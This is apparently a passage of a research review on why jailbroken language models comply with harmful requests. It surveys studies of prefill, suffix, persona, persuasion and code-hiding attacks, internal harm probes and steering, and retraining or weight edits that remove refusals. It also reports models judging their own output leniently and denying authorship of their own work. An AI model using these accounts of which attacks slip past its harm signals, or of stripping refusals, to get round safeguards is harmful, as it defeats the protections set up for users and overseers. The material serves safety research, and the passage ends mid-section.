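The prefill experiment with Gemma belongs in the last row, and it shows that the design needs a fourth factor, whether the model is continuing an answer or starting a new turn. Gemma almost always continued the harmful answer but usually refused once it could start a new turn. The continuations contradict the finished-text explanation, at least for prefills, because Gemma already had plenty of harmful text in view. The refusals are a problem for any explanation in which the jailbreak keeps its influence for as long as it stays in view. The simplest account is that a prefill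 works by putting the model partway through an answer. A prefill also can't be varied fully independently of whether an answer is present, since it is the beginning of one.

The table leaves out the possibility that the judge reacts to surface features, because detecting this requires harmless versions of the same conditions, such as harmless requests with the same suffix or story around them and harmless answers to jailbreak attempts.

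Adding harmless versions of all eight combinations would give 16 conditions. Running 200 texts through each condition for four types of attack would take 12,800 runs, which is feasible for small models. The persuasive attacks would probably be the most informative, because an argument that a request is justified could persuade a model whether it is answering or judging.

Even a complete set of results couldn't establish that a model knew a request was harmful when it complied. A model that flags an attacked request may have detected the harm only because someone asked about it, and one that refuses in a new turn may have detected it only once that turn began. The experiment could rule out several rival explanations, but premise 4 would still need evidence from the time of compliance.

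## Whether the judge is the same model judging its own work

Premise 2 of the argument for knowing compliance is that the later judge and the complying model are the same in the respects that matter. They can share weights, a conversation and a role (the default assistant or a character the jailbreak told the model to play). Standard self-examination guarantees only that they share weights.

### Weights, conversation and role

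Philosophers disagree about which of these would make two runs of a language model the same individual. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), David Chalmers rejects the view that the individual is the model itself, partly because a model doesn't change during a conversation. He identifies the individual with a "thread", a series of instances that carry on the same conversation, even if the service switches models partway through. *Where is the Mind?* prefers the "virtual instance", which is one model running on one conversation, whatever the hardware. On both views, the fresh instance that judges an answer harmful is a different individual from the one that wrote it.

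The argument that the model knowingly complied doesn't depend on whether the judge counts as the same model. A clerk who stamped a false expense claim is the same person the next morning, but that doesn't show whether she noticed the problem when she stamped it. The argument requires that both runs use the same weights and that those weights detect harm in any conversation and any role. A fresh instance's verdict is good evidence that the weights can detect the harm in one conversation and one role, but it doesn't show that they do so in others.

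A language model computes its activations from the text it receives, so restarting the software makes no difference in itself. If a tester copied the whole jailbroken conversation into a new session, with the same labels for who wrote what, the model would compute practically the same activations, though any hidden reasoning that the software had discarded would be missing. A standard self-examination is different because the tester copies only the answer and presents it as part of the user's message.

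### Asking in the same conversation

When a tester asks a model about its own harmful answer in the same conversation, the model may defend, apologize for or condemn the answer. There doesn't seem to be a good count of how often each happens after a jailbreak, but several experiments come close to measuring this.

Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for models' leniency toward their own work in the original conversation. To find its cause, they varied how a text was presented separately from who had written it. Telling the judge who wrote the text hardly mattered. In a new conversation, a model's average risk ratings for the same insecure code typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the code to that model, to another model or to nobody. The ratings fell much further when the code appeared in the model's own earlier turn and the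 model had actually written it.

Both conditions seem to matter, at least for code. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged code by GPT-5, it separated working code from failing code with a score of 0.99, even when the code was presented as Claude's own. Models did worse when they judged their own code in the same formats. Nobody attacked the models in this experiment, so a jailbreak still in the context can't explain the difference, though it could also make a model lenient. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4 on insecure code, letting the model reason longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

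The results were different when the researchers took essays that the models hadn't written and presented them as the models' own. On average, three of the ten models rated these essays less harmful and seven rated them more harmful. The largest drop was 0.74 points, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the largest rise was 2.42 points, for Gemma 3 27B. So a model doesn't automatically rate text as less harmful because it appears in its own turn. Khullar and colleagues describe lenient shifts as more common, which is hard to reconcile with these averages unless they are counting individual essays.

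In the prefill experiment by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, Gemma 2 flagged nearly all of the harmful responses placed in its own turn, but another model had written most of that text. If self-attribution bias depends on the model having written the text itself, the experiment mostly avoids that bias. The result shows that Gemma can flag harmful text that follows a harmful request and is labeled as its own, but it may overstate how readily Gemma would flag an answer it had written entirely by itself.

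A model can also acknowledge that its text is harmful and then repeat the harmful part. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) had models revise toxic text in the same conversation. After one revision, average toxicity fell from 0.31 to 0.18 at a low temperature and from 0.27 to 0.17 at a higher one. In one example, however, the model acknowledged that an insult made its text mildly toxic, then offered a "less toxic" version that still contained the insult.

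### Noticing without a question

Models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they correct in text from outside, even though they use the same weights in both cases. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by placing the same factual or mathematical error either in the model's own output or in outside text. The "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models also wrote many more words that signal a correction when the error came from outside, 179.5% more on one set of math problems. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after an error made models more likely to correct it.

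These results are about errors, not harm, and a model might detect an error internally without correcting it. Still, they are a reason not to infer premise 4 from the weights alone, since the models had the knowledge to catch the errors but kept writing without correcting them. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a new session for this reason, although it didn't measure the blind spot directly.

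Models sometimes return to safe answers after a jailbreak. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 597 conversations in which students tried to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a small open model. A safety classifier called Llama Guard flagged at least one unsafe answer in 202 of them, and in 87 of those (43%) the model later gave a safe answer. A larger version of the classifier flagged 193 conversations, and the model later gave a safe answer in 66 of them (34%).

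But "recovery" means only that a safe answer followed an unsafe one. The student's next message may have been harmless, in which case the model didn't need to recognize anything. The labels are also rough. People and the smaller classifier agreed on 77% of conversations, and if that figure covers the same 597, people judged the attack successful in only about 74 of the 202 that the classifier called unsafe.

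*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trained models to produce a special marker after a partial unsafe answer and then write a new one. The unsafe text stayed in the model's context, but the software removed it from what the user saw. The new answers were almost always safe. This shows that a model can learn to respond to harm in its own unfinished answer, but not that a model without this training would detect the harm.

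### Recognizing and favoring its own writing

A fresh instance might also recognize its own style and judge the text more leniently. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this with summaries of news articles. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries and asked each model which one it had written and, separately, which one was better. GPT-4 recognized its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from those written by people, but not from those written by the GPT models. All three models favored their own summaries.

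When GPT-4 was shown only one summary at a time, it very rarely said it had written any of them, including its own. So a model's answer to "Did you write this?" can reflect a general tendency to say no instead of whether it recognizes the text.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and found that the better a model was at this, the more it favored them. When they labeled the summaries with the wrong authors, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary with their own name on it, but only on one of two sets of articles. There was no clear effect on the other set or for Llama 2. This differs from Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship hardly matters, perhaps because labels matter more when a model chooses between two summaries than when it rates a single piece of code.

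Panickssery and colleagues use "self" to mean the same underlying model, possibly with a different prompt, and don't claim that the model has a concept of itself. If models' favoritism toward their own writing extends to judging harm, a fresh instance will miss some harmful answers that it would have flagged had another model written them. The high flagging rates for blatant harm suggest the effect is small in those cases, but it could matter in borderline ones.

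Models can also react to their own writing without anyone asking about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, and the sum runs over every possible next token. *H* is zero when the model is certain of the next token. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

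Llama-3.1-70B's uncertainty also depended on its role. It was lowest when the model read text in the persona that had written it, especially when that persona was the default assistant. So if a jailbreak makes a model write as a burglar, the text may be somewhat less familiar to the default assistant that later judges it. But this experiment measured familiarity, so it doesn't show that a change of role affects whether a model detects harm.

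### Words the model didn't choose

An answer that begins with a prefill is only partly the model's own. If an attacker supplies the first 40 tokens and the model writes the next 200, the model is continuing an opening it might almost never have produced itself. A judge that rates the whole answer harmful may be doing so because of the attacker's 40 tokens. PARDEN, among other papers, collected most of its harmful outputs with prefills. A tester could check whether a model judges its own contribution harmful by showing it only the continuation, or by using a persona attack, in which the model writes every word of the answer.

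Models can sometimes tell when someone else wrote text that is presented as theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, because a model might deny writing a harmful text just because it is harmful. They kept only the questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, let the model continue and asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

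Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text that was its own. It often went back to its usual preference without reporting the insertion, and sometimes reported the insertion without going back. When the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, it reported the insertion but still followed it in 28% of cases. Disowning a text is therefore partly separate from not acting on it, much as a stated verdict is partly separate from a signal that influences action.

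When the inserted text described seriously harmful actions, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing it 88% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable harmful text that the model had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing such text. The model may have reasoned that it wouldn't do such things. Other results make this plausible. Some models were more likely to claim coding work that had succeeded than work that had failed, and Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing most of its own successful work. Models also used clues such as style and hidden formatting. A model that denies writing a text can therefore be judging the text's quality or character rather than remembering whether it wrote it.

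Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model consults its earlier internal state. The experiment, which Anthropic first published in 2025, had four steps:

1. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind.
2. The researcher forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that. It usually said that the word was an accident.
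4. He repeated the test after adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the original sentence.

With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a random word served as a control, and adding the forced word's own pattern only after the word appeared didn't have a similar effect. These controls suggest that the model's answer depended partly on its state before the word appeared, not only on the words in the conversation.

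This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a verdict on a pasted text, but it is limited. The model claimed that it meant to say "bread", which was false because the researcher had chosen the word. Lindsey also stresses that introspection usually fails. In a related test, models had to notice and name a concept added to their activations, and Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time.

Other work raises doubts about how informative such reports are. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the related test on Qwen and Llama models and found that they often noticed an added concept but misnamed it, frequently guessing "apple". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points to evidence that altering a model's activations can make it more likely to say yes, and that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to their input.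 The random-word control helps with the bias toward yes. But if models can detect something unusual without being able to identify it, their reports may do little to show whether they registered harm.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar dependence on stored information in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and made its answer begin with haggis. When asked, the model reported that someone else had supplied the opening. It stopped reporting this when they replaced its stored computations for the request with those for a request to describe haggis, even if they did so after it had finished the answer. However, the replacement may have changed how the model interpreted the request, as well as what it had intended to say. The forced-word experiment is less open to this objection, because Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence.

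### Knowledge about a text

By Lindsey's criteria, a model that works out that it has been jailbroken by reading its own strange answers isn't introspecting, because anyone else could draw the same conclusion from the same words. A fresh instance that judges a pasted answer has nothing else to go on. If *w* is the model's weights, *t* the text, *q* the rest of the judge's prompt, *V* the verdict and *K* the claim that the complying model registered the harm, then

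P(*V* | *w*, *t*, *q*, *K*) = P(*V* | *w*, *t*, *q*)

For given weights, text and question, the judge is exactly as likely to label the text harmful whether or not the complying model registered the harm. A tester can still learn from the verdict what a model with those weights is able to detect, which is a reason to take premise 4 seriously. But a tester who already knows how the model classifies that text learns nothing more about what happened when the model wrote it by asking again.

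In the original conversation, the model's later report may not reflect what it registered while writing, because the jailbreak influences both. Researchers could test whether a report of noticing harm depends on what the model registered by adapting the forced-word experiment. They would strengthen or weaken the harm signal while the model processes a fixed answer, restore normal processing, and then ask whether it had noticed any harm as it wrote. If the report draws on that earlier state, it should change, while a fresh instance's verdict on the same text would not.

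## Whether harm is registered inside the model while it complies

Premise 4 is that the complying model had already registered the harm. Researchers can test this by recording the activations of open models during a jailbreak and looking for signs that the model registered the harm. They have found such signs for most of the attacks tested, though with some attacks the signs appear only after the model has begun its answer.

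### Directions and probes

As a model processes a text, each layer, or stage of the computation, produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token. These lists are called activations, and researchers can treat each one as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the activations for harmful requests tend to be in one region and those for harmless requests in another, researchers can estimate how harmful a new request is from where its activations are.

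The simplest method compares the average for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference, (4, 1), is the direction from harmless to harmful. A new request at (4, 3) is closer to the harmful average, so the method classifies it as harmful. A researcher can also add the direction to a model's activations while it runs, which is called steering. In this example, adding (4, 1) to an average harmless request would move it to the harmful average.

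A probe learns its own weighting of the numbers from labeled examples. A common type computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *h* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. Researchers often rate a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance).

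Neither method shows what a direction represents. In the example above, the second number might measure whether the user phrased the request as an order. If more of the harmful examples than the harmless ones were orders, the direction would partly reflect that phrasing, and a politely worded harmful request would get a lower reading.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could stand for harm or for refusal. To tell these apart, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses exceptions from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. These were harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused, such as a question to Llama 3 about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

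They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template, the markers that the software adds to close the user's turn and open the model's. At both points, the model has already processed the whole request.

At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that a model had answered mostly lay closer to the harmful ones it had refused, and harmless requests that it had refused mostly lay closer to the harmless ones it had answered. At the end of the template, these requests grouped instead by whether the model refused them. The model therefore seems to represent a request's harmfulness a few tokens before it represents its own refusal.

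The researchers turned the first reading into a harmfulness score:

Δ = (1/*L*) Σ [cos(*h*ₗ, *μ*ₗ harmful) − cos(*h*ₗ, *μ*ₗ harmless)]

The sum runs over all *L* layers. Here *h*ₗ is the request's activations at layer *l*, taken at the last token of the instruction, and the two *μ*ₗ are the average activations at that layer for harmful and harmless requests. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A request with a similarity of 0.8 to the harmful average and 0.6 to the harmless average at every layer would score 0.2. A request counts as harmful if its score is positive.

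The researchers call this score the model's "belief" of harmfulness, a stronger word than the measurement justifies, since the score only shows where a request lies relative to two averages. They tested separately, by steering, whether the model uses that information.

### Steering and the inverted question

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, depending on the layer. Adding the refusal direction, which the researchers found the same way at the end of the template, made it refuse as many as 100%. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that models use the harm signal when they refuse, but that the signal isn't always enough to produce a refusal.

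Since both directions can cause refusals, this test can't show that they represent different things. The researchers therefore used a task called reply inversion, in which they appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, if the request could cause harm, and "No", which sounds like refusal, if it couldn't.

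Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. So the harmfulness direction affects the model's stated verdict, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether the model produces words of refusal.

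The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because it did almost nothing when restricted to the request. This difference makes the harmfulness result more convincing, since the model must have carried the altered information forward from the request to its answer. However, because the question was about harm, the experiment shows that a model can use the signal when asked, but not how much it uses the signal when nobody asks.

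The internal pattern for harm also varies with the category of risk. The researchers computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category, then tried subtracting different ones to make Qwen2 judge requests about hate, harassment and violence to be harmless. The direction for that category worked every time, as did the one for adult content, but the one for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time.

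### Which attacks hide the harm

If a jailbreak works by making a harmful request look harmless, the harmfulness score should fall below zero. The table shows how often the score was still on the correct side of zero. The first three rows cover only successful attacks.

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an optimized suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Harmful, in a template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
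| Harmful, reworded to persuade | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Harmful, worded plainly, but answered | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless, but refused | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |

The score rarely missed the harm when the jailbreak was a suffix. With templates, it missed the harm nearly half the time in Qwen2 but never in the Llama models. With persuasion, it missed the harm in 25% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. The fourth row covers harmful requests that the models answered without any jailbreak. In Qwen2, the score missed the harm in nearly half of these, so the model may not have registered it.

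The low figures for persuasion may mean that the models correctly represented the reworded requests as less harmful. Persuasive rewording changes the request itself, for instance by turning a demand for a break-in plan into an exercise about defending a network. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe requests, caught no more than 17.8% of these prompts. The harm may have become clear only when the models answered.

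The high figures for suffixes may instead be overestimates, because the suffix itself could raise the harmfulness score. When Brown and colleagues asked small models to judge requests with optimized suffixes, the models labeled even a request to draw a portrait unsafe. The table includes no harmless requests with suffixes, so it can't rule out this effect.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) included a control of this kind for role-play in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into the same role-play prompts. Models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without the role-play and between 0% and 10.4% with it, depending on the model and the set of requests.

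For each pair of conditions, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Any effect that the role-play has on all requests equally cancels out in this subtraction. They then measured how much of the original difference survived:

*ρ* = (*δ*·*r*) / (*r*·*r*)

Here *r* is the difference between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and *δ* is the difference with it. A value of 1 means the difference along the original direction is as strong as it was without role-play, and 0 means none of it is left.

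When role-play had turned a refusal into an answer, *ρ* in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the tokens that open the reply. For requests that the models still refused, *ρ* over those opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. So the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but much less of that distinction was present where the answer begins.

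These are averages over groups, so they can't show that a model registered the harm in any particular request. For most of the models, the unmodified requests also came with a short system message that the role-play versions lacked. Gemma 2 had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the message probably didn't cause it.

### Why a prefill can't change the prompt's harm score

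A prefill leaves the user's request unchanged, so it might seem to be the clearest case of knowing compliance. Kwon examined prefill attacks in a single-author preprint from July 2026. Most of the models tested have 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, far fewer than current commercial systems, though some tests use models with up to 14 billion.

Kwon trained a probe on activations at the last token of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.996. When the answer began with a short agreeable phrase, the model's refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The requests it now answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. In the other three small models, the answered requests averaged between 0.91 and 0.98.

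The prefill couldn't have lowered these scores. A language model computes the activations for each token from that token and the ones before it:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

If the prompt ends at token *t*, the prefill begins at token *t* + 1, and nothing after *t* can affect *h*ₜ. The score would be the same with a prefill, a refusal or no answer. Kwon acknowledges that the attack leaves the score unchanged because of how these models work, and that this isn't an experimental finding.

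The experiment did establish that the score was high to begin with. When the model complied, its activations already contained strong evidence of harm before the answer started. This supports premise 4, if the premise is read as a claim about an internal harm signal.

Kwon also reports that the requests the model answered scored about as high (0.975) as those it refused (0.966). But the "refused" group consists of the harmful requests without the prefill, so the two groups are largely the same requests and their scores were unlikely to differ much.

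A weaker prefill, using a noncommittal opening phrase, gives a more informative comparison. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The refused requests had higher harm scores on average, as expected if the harm signal still had some influence. The scores predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.63 at a layer in the middle of the model and 0.72 at the best layer. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal hardly better than chance (0.50 to 0.54).

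With 70 requests, this is weak evidence. By a standard formula, the AUC of 0.63 has a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.76, so it is barely significant, if at all. The 0.72 comes from picking the best layer after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. More severe requests may also differ in topic and formality.

Kwon's steering experiment provides better evidence that the signal can influence the answer. During the full-strength attack, adding the harm direction to the activations of the prefill and the answer brought refusals back to 48%, compared with 14% on average for a random direction of the same size. When Kwon computed the harm direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

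The effect depended heavily on when the direction was added. Adding it over the first half of the measured stretch, which included the prefill, restored as many refusals as adding it over the whole stretch. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to the prompt had no effect. The harm signal could therefore stop the answer only if it was strong in the opening words, but the model's existing signal was in the prompt.

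### Passive continuation

The phrase "complied anyway" suggests that the attack overrode some inclination in the model to refuse. Kwon tested a simpler possibility, that the model just continues whatever text comes before.

Models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill. In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24% and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt as a control, refusals stayed at 1%.

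In the base version of the model, the same change reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. This comparison is important because the base version has no trained refusal for the attack to defeat. In a base model with 7 billion weights, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%.

So a prefill influences a model that was never trained to refuse about as strongly as it does a safety-trained one. This favors passive continuation as the main explanation, because the attack would work without suppressing anything specific to safety. Safety training still makes some difference. When Kwon weakened the prefill's influence, some probability moved away from continuing it, and the share that went to refusal words was about eight times as large in the safety-trained model as in the base model.

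Passive continuation is compatible with knowing compliance as defined here, since the model can register harm and still continue. But it counts against the idea that the model weighed the harm and decided to answer. Once the answer had begun with agreement, the harm signal in the prompt may have had little effect on each next word.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, describe two competing tendencies in the model. They studied a related attack that leads the model to continue a text instead of replying to it. They switched off individual attention heads in the model and found that some supported refusal and others supported continuing the text. Strengthening the two kinds of head had opposite effects on attack success.

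This doesn't contradict Kwon's result. Models learn to continue text first and to refuse later, and refusal can be too weak when the answer begins. "Competition" may only mean that the two kinds of component have opposite effects on the next word.

### Harm signals that appear during the answer

The measurements so far mostly concern the prompt. In a July 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Chua and colleagues also looked for harm in the activations of the answer. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer, then subtracted the average for harmless answers from the average for harmful ones. They compared the resulting harmfulness direction for answers with the one for prompts.

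They tested three types of attack, and on Llama each had a different effect on the prompt:

- A persona left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal.
- Automated rewriting, in which another model keeps rephrasing the request, pushed the harm signal below its level for ordinary harmless requests. The refusal signal was active.
- Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both signals, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

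Once the model began to answer, the harm signal was strong for the persona and rewriting attacks, even though the rewritten requests themselves had produced no harm signal. For code, the signal was weaker but still distinguishable from the one in harmless answers.

Chua and colleagues write that the model knows what it is producing but fails to turn that knowledge into refusal. A more cautious reading is that the model represents the content of the words it has already written. Their direction separates harmful text from harmless text, and a model would probably have similar activations if it read the same passage written by someone else.

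One of Kwon's controls suggests that such readings reflect the content of the answer's opening more than any decision about the request. On harmful requests, the reading at the start of the answer was 2.80 without an attack and 0.22 with an agreeable prefill. It fell further, to −0.82, when Kwon made the answer open as if to introduce a fun fact. The drop with the agreeable prefill therefore may not mean that the attack suppressed the harm signal.

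Chua and colleagues also say that the signals during the answer come too late to redirect it. They cite Qi and colleagues' work on shallow safety training as support, but don't test the claim by strengthening the signals at different points. An average over 32 tokens can't show whether the harm signal came before or after the first harmful phrase. Kwon's finding that steering works early in the answer and not later fits their claim, but it comes from prefills, which Chua and colleagues didn't study.

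Their training experiment suggests that a harm signal can still help the model stop even if it appears only during the answer. Linking the harm and refusal signals only during the answer reduced attack success about as much, on average, as linking them in the prompt as well. However, the reduction may be due to the explicit refusals in the training data rather than to the link.

### Comparing the attacks

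The table summarizes what these studies found about when harm is registered. "Registered" means only that the researchers could read harm from the model's activations.

| Type of attack | Before answering | During the answer | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Yes, and the attack can't change it | Unclear, because the reading depends on the opening words | Kwon |
| Optimized suffix | Nearly always | Not measured | *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* |
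| Persona or template | Usually, though less often in Qwen2 | Yes, for personas | *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*; Chua and colleagues |
| Role-play scenario | Yes, on average, but weakly where the reply begins | Not measured | Chowdhury and colleagues |
| Persuasion | In 42% to 75% of cases | Not measured | *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* |
| Automated rewriting | No, at least in Llama | Yes | Chua and colleagues |
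| Request hidden in code | No | Weakly | Chua and colleagues |

Some entries in the table are uncertain because Chua and colleagues report them inconsistently. For Qwen, they describe the harm signal under rewriting as moderate to high in one place and negative in another. They call the signal for code moderate in their results but say in their limitations that the model treats such attacks as fully benign at both stages. No attack in the table clearly leaves harm unregistered throughout, but hiding the request in code comes closest.

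Different attacks fit different explanations of the model's later verdict. Prefills, suffixes and personas are the best candidates for knowing compliance, because the harm signal is present before the model writes its first word. Persuasion often weakens the signal, which is consistent with the verdict changing later because the persuasive wording is gone. Automated rewriting fits the explanation that the harm becomes visible only in the finished text.

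If a fresh instance flagged 98% of the outputs from all these attacks as harmful, that figure would combine cases in which the model registered the harm beforehand with cases in which it didn't. A tester would need to know which attacks produced the outputs to interpret the figure.

### From readable to recognized

All of this assumes that a readable pattern is a sign that the model registered harm, and there are good reasons to be careful with that assumption.

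The pattern may partly track phrasing. Kwon's probe was trained on one set of harmful requests and gave new requests from that set an average score of 0.97, but unsafe requests from another set, with different wording, averaged only 0.49. The probe's response was specific to the way the first set was written, though it wasn't simply a reaction to alarming words. Harmless requests full of such words scored 0.21, and removing the words from harmful requests barely changed the score. Training the probe on more varied harmful requests made it more sensitive, but the share of alarming-sounding harmless requests that it flagged rose from 12% to 64%.

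The harmfulness score in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* has the same limitation. When built on Qwen2, it caught only 21.5% of the sexual content in a set of texts from OpenAI. Adding about 50 examples of such content to the harmful average raised this to 94.1%. The model hadn't changed, so its activations must have already contained the information, but the first version of the score didn't use the right direction to detect it.

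A low reading is therefore also ambiguous. When a probe finds no harm in a request hidden in code, the model may not have detected the harm, or it may represent harm in code with a pattern that the probe never learned. This makes the "no" entries in the table less certain than the "yes" entries. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks in the examples from which researchers compute the directions, which would help show which explanation is right.

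Phrasing is less of a problem when the refused and answered requests come from the same set, because a probe can't separate them by source. Kwon's weakened-prefill test and the paired requests of Chowdhury and colleagues both have this advantage.

Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. A model has to represent the words of a request to respond to them, so a powerful enough classifier could work out from the activations that the request is harmful even if the model never did. Researchers use simple probes partly for this reason, since a pattern that a simple probe can read is more likely to be one that the model has already worked out. This makes it more plausible that the model uses the information, but doesn't show that it does.

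Steering can show that a pattern is able to change a model's behavior, but only with the right controls. In one test, Kwon replaced the model's activations at the start of a prefilled answer with the average for harmful requests, and refusals rose to 100%. Inserting the average for harmless requests also produced 100%, so the result is weak evidence that the harm signal caused the refusals. Any large disruption at that point kept the prefill from making the model comply. Even some random directions restored up to 60% of refusals, although the average was much lower.

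Adding the harm direction had a clear effect even when compared with adding random directions. But an artificial boost can have effects that the natural signal doesn't. Chowdhury and colleagues made edits at the point where the reply begins, and these reduced harmful answers on average in all four of their models when the prompts had no persona. One of the edits, which reversed the effect of the scenario, also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. That edit made the models refuse more, but not necessarily in response to harm.

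Removing a component gives better evidence of whether the model uses it. Deng and colleagues used the inverted question to test whether the attention heads that support refusal also help the model recognize harm. Switching off these heads in Llama 2 reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, the share stayed at 97.1%. Refusal and harm recognition therefore seem to share components in Llama 2 but to be largely separate in Qwen2.5, at least for the heads they tested. A finding about how one model registers harm may not apply to another.

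The harm signal may sometimes affect the answer. Kwon noticed that some models under a prefill wrote that the activity was illegal and then gave the procedure anyway. The remark could come from the harm signal, or it could be a stock phrase common in such text. Weakening the signal while the model writes would help distinguish these explanations. If the remarks disappeared and the rest of the answer stayed the same, the signal would have influenced what the model wrote without being strong enough to stop it from complying.

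## Models retrained to comply that still call the request harmful

A jailbreak can change a model's weights instead of its prompt. The harmful request can then be made in plain words, so testers have no persona, suffix or prefill to remove before asking the model whether the request is harmful. If the altered model complies with a request and also calls it harmful, testers can't attribute that judgment to removing a deceptive prompt.

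In the main study of this kind, *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made two small open models comply with harmful requests and then asked the altered models to judge such requests. Because the models judged requests instead of their own finished outputs, the results can't show how often a retrained model flags its own answers. The results are more useful than that rate in one respect, though, because a model receives the request before it writes its first word and could in principle refuse if it recognizes the harm.

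### Three ways to remove refusals

Kabir and Tiganj started with safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and altered each in three ways:

- In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce harmful answers to harmful requests.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, another model scores how seriously each one violates a safety policy, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.
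- To remove a refusal direction, the researchers find a direction in the activations that goes with refusing, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer write along it.

All six altered models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness when given harmful requests directly. They differed more on another set of requests. The imitation-trained version of Llama complied with 46% of these and the reinforcement-trained version with 81%, compared with 23% for the original.

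The reinforcement learning probably didn't teach the models that harmful requests are harmless. When Kabir and Tiganj trained models on a handful of requests from a single category, such as deception, the answers averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness across 16 categories. Models trained on privacy requests were the main exception. A few examples of one kind of harm can hardly have changed how a model classifies all the others, but they could have weakened its general tendency to refuse.

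### Verdicts on the request

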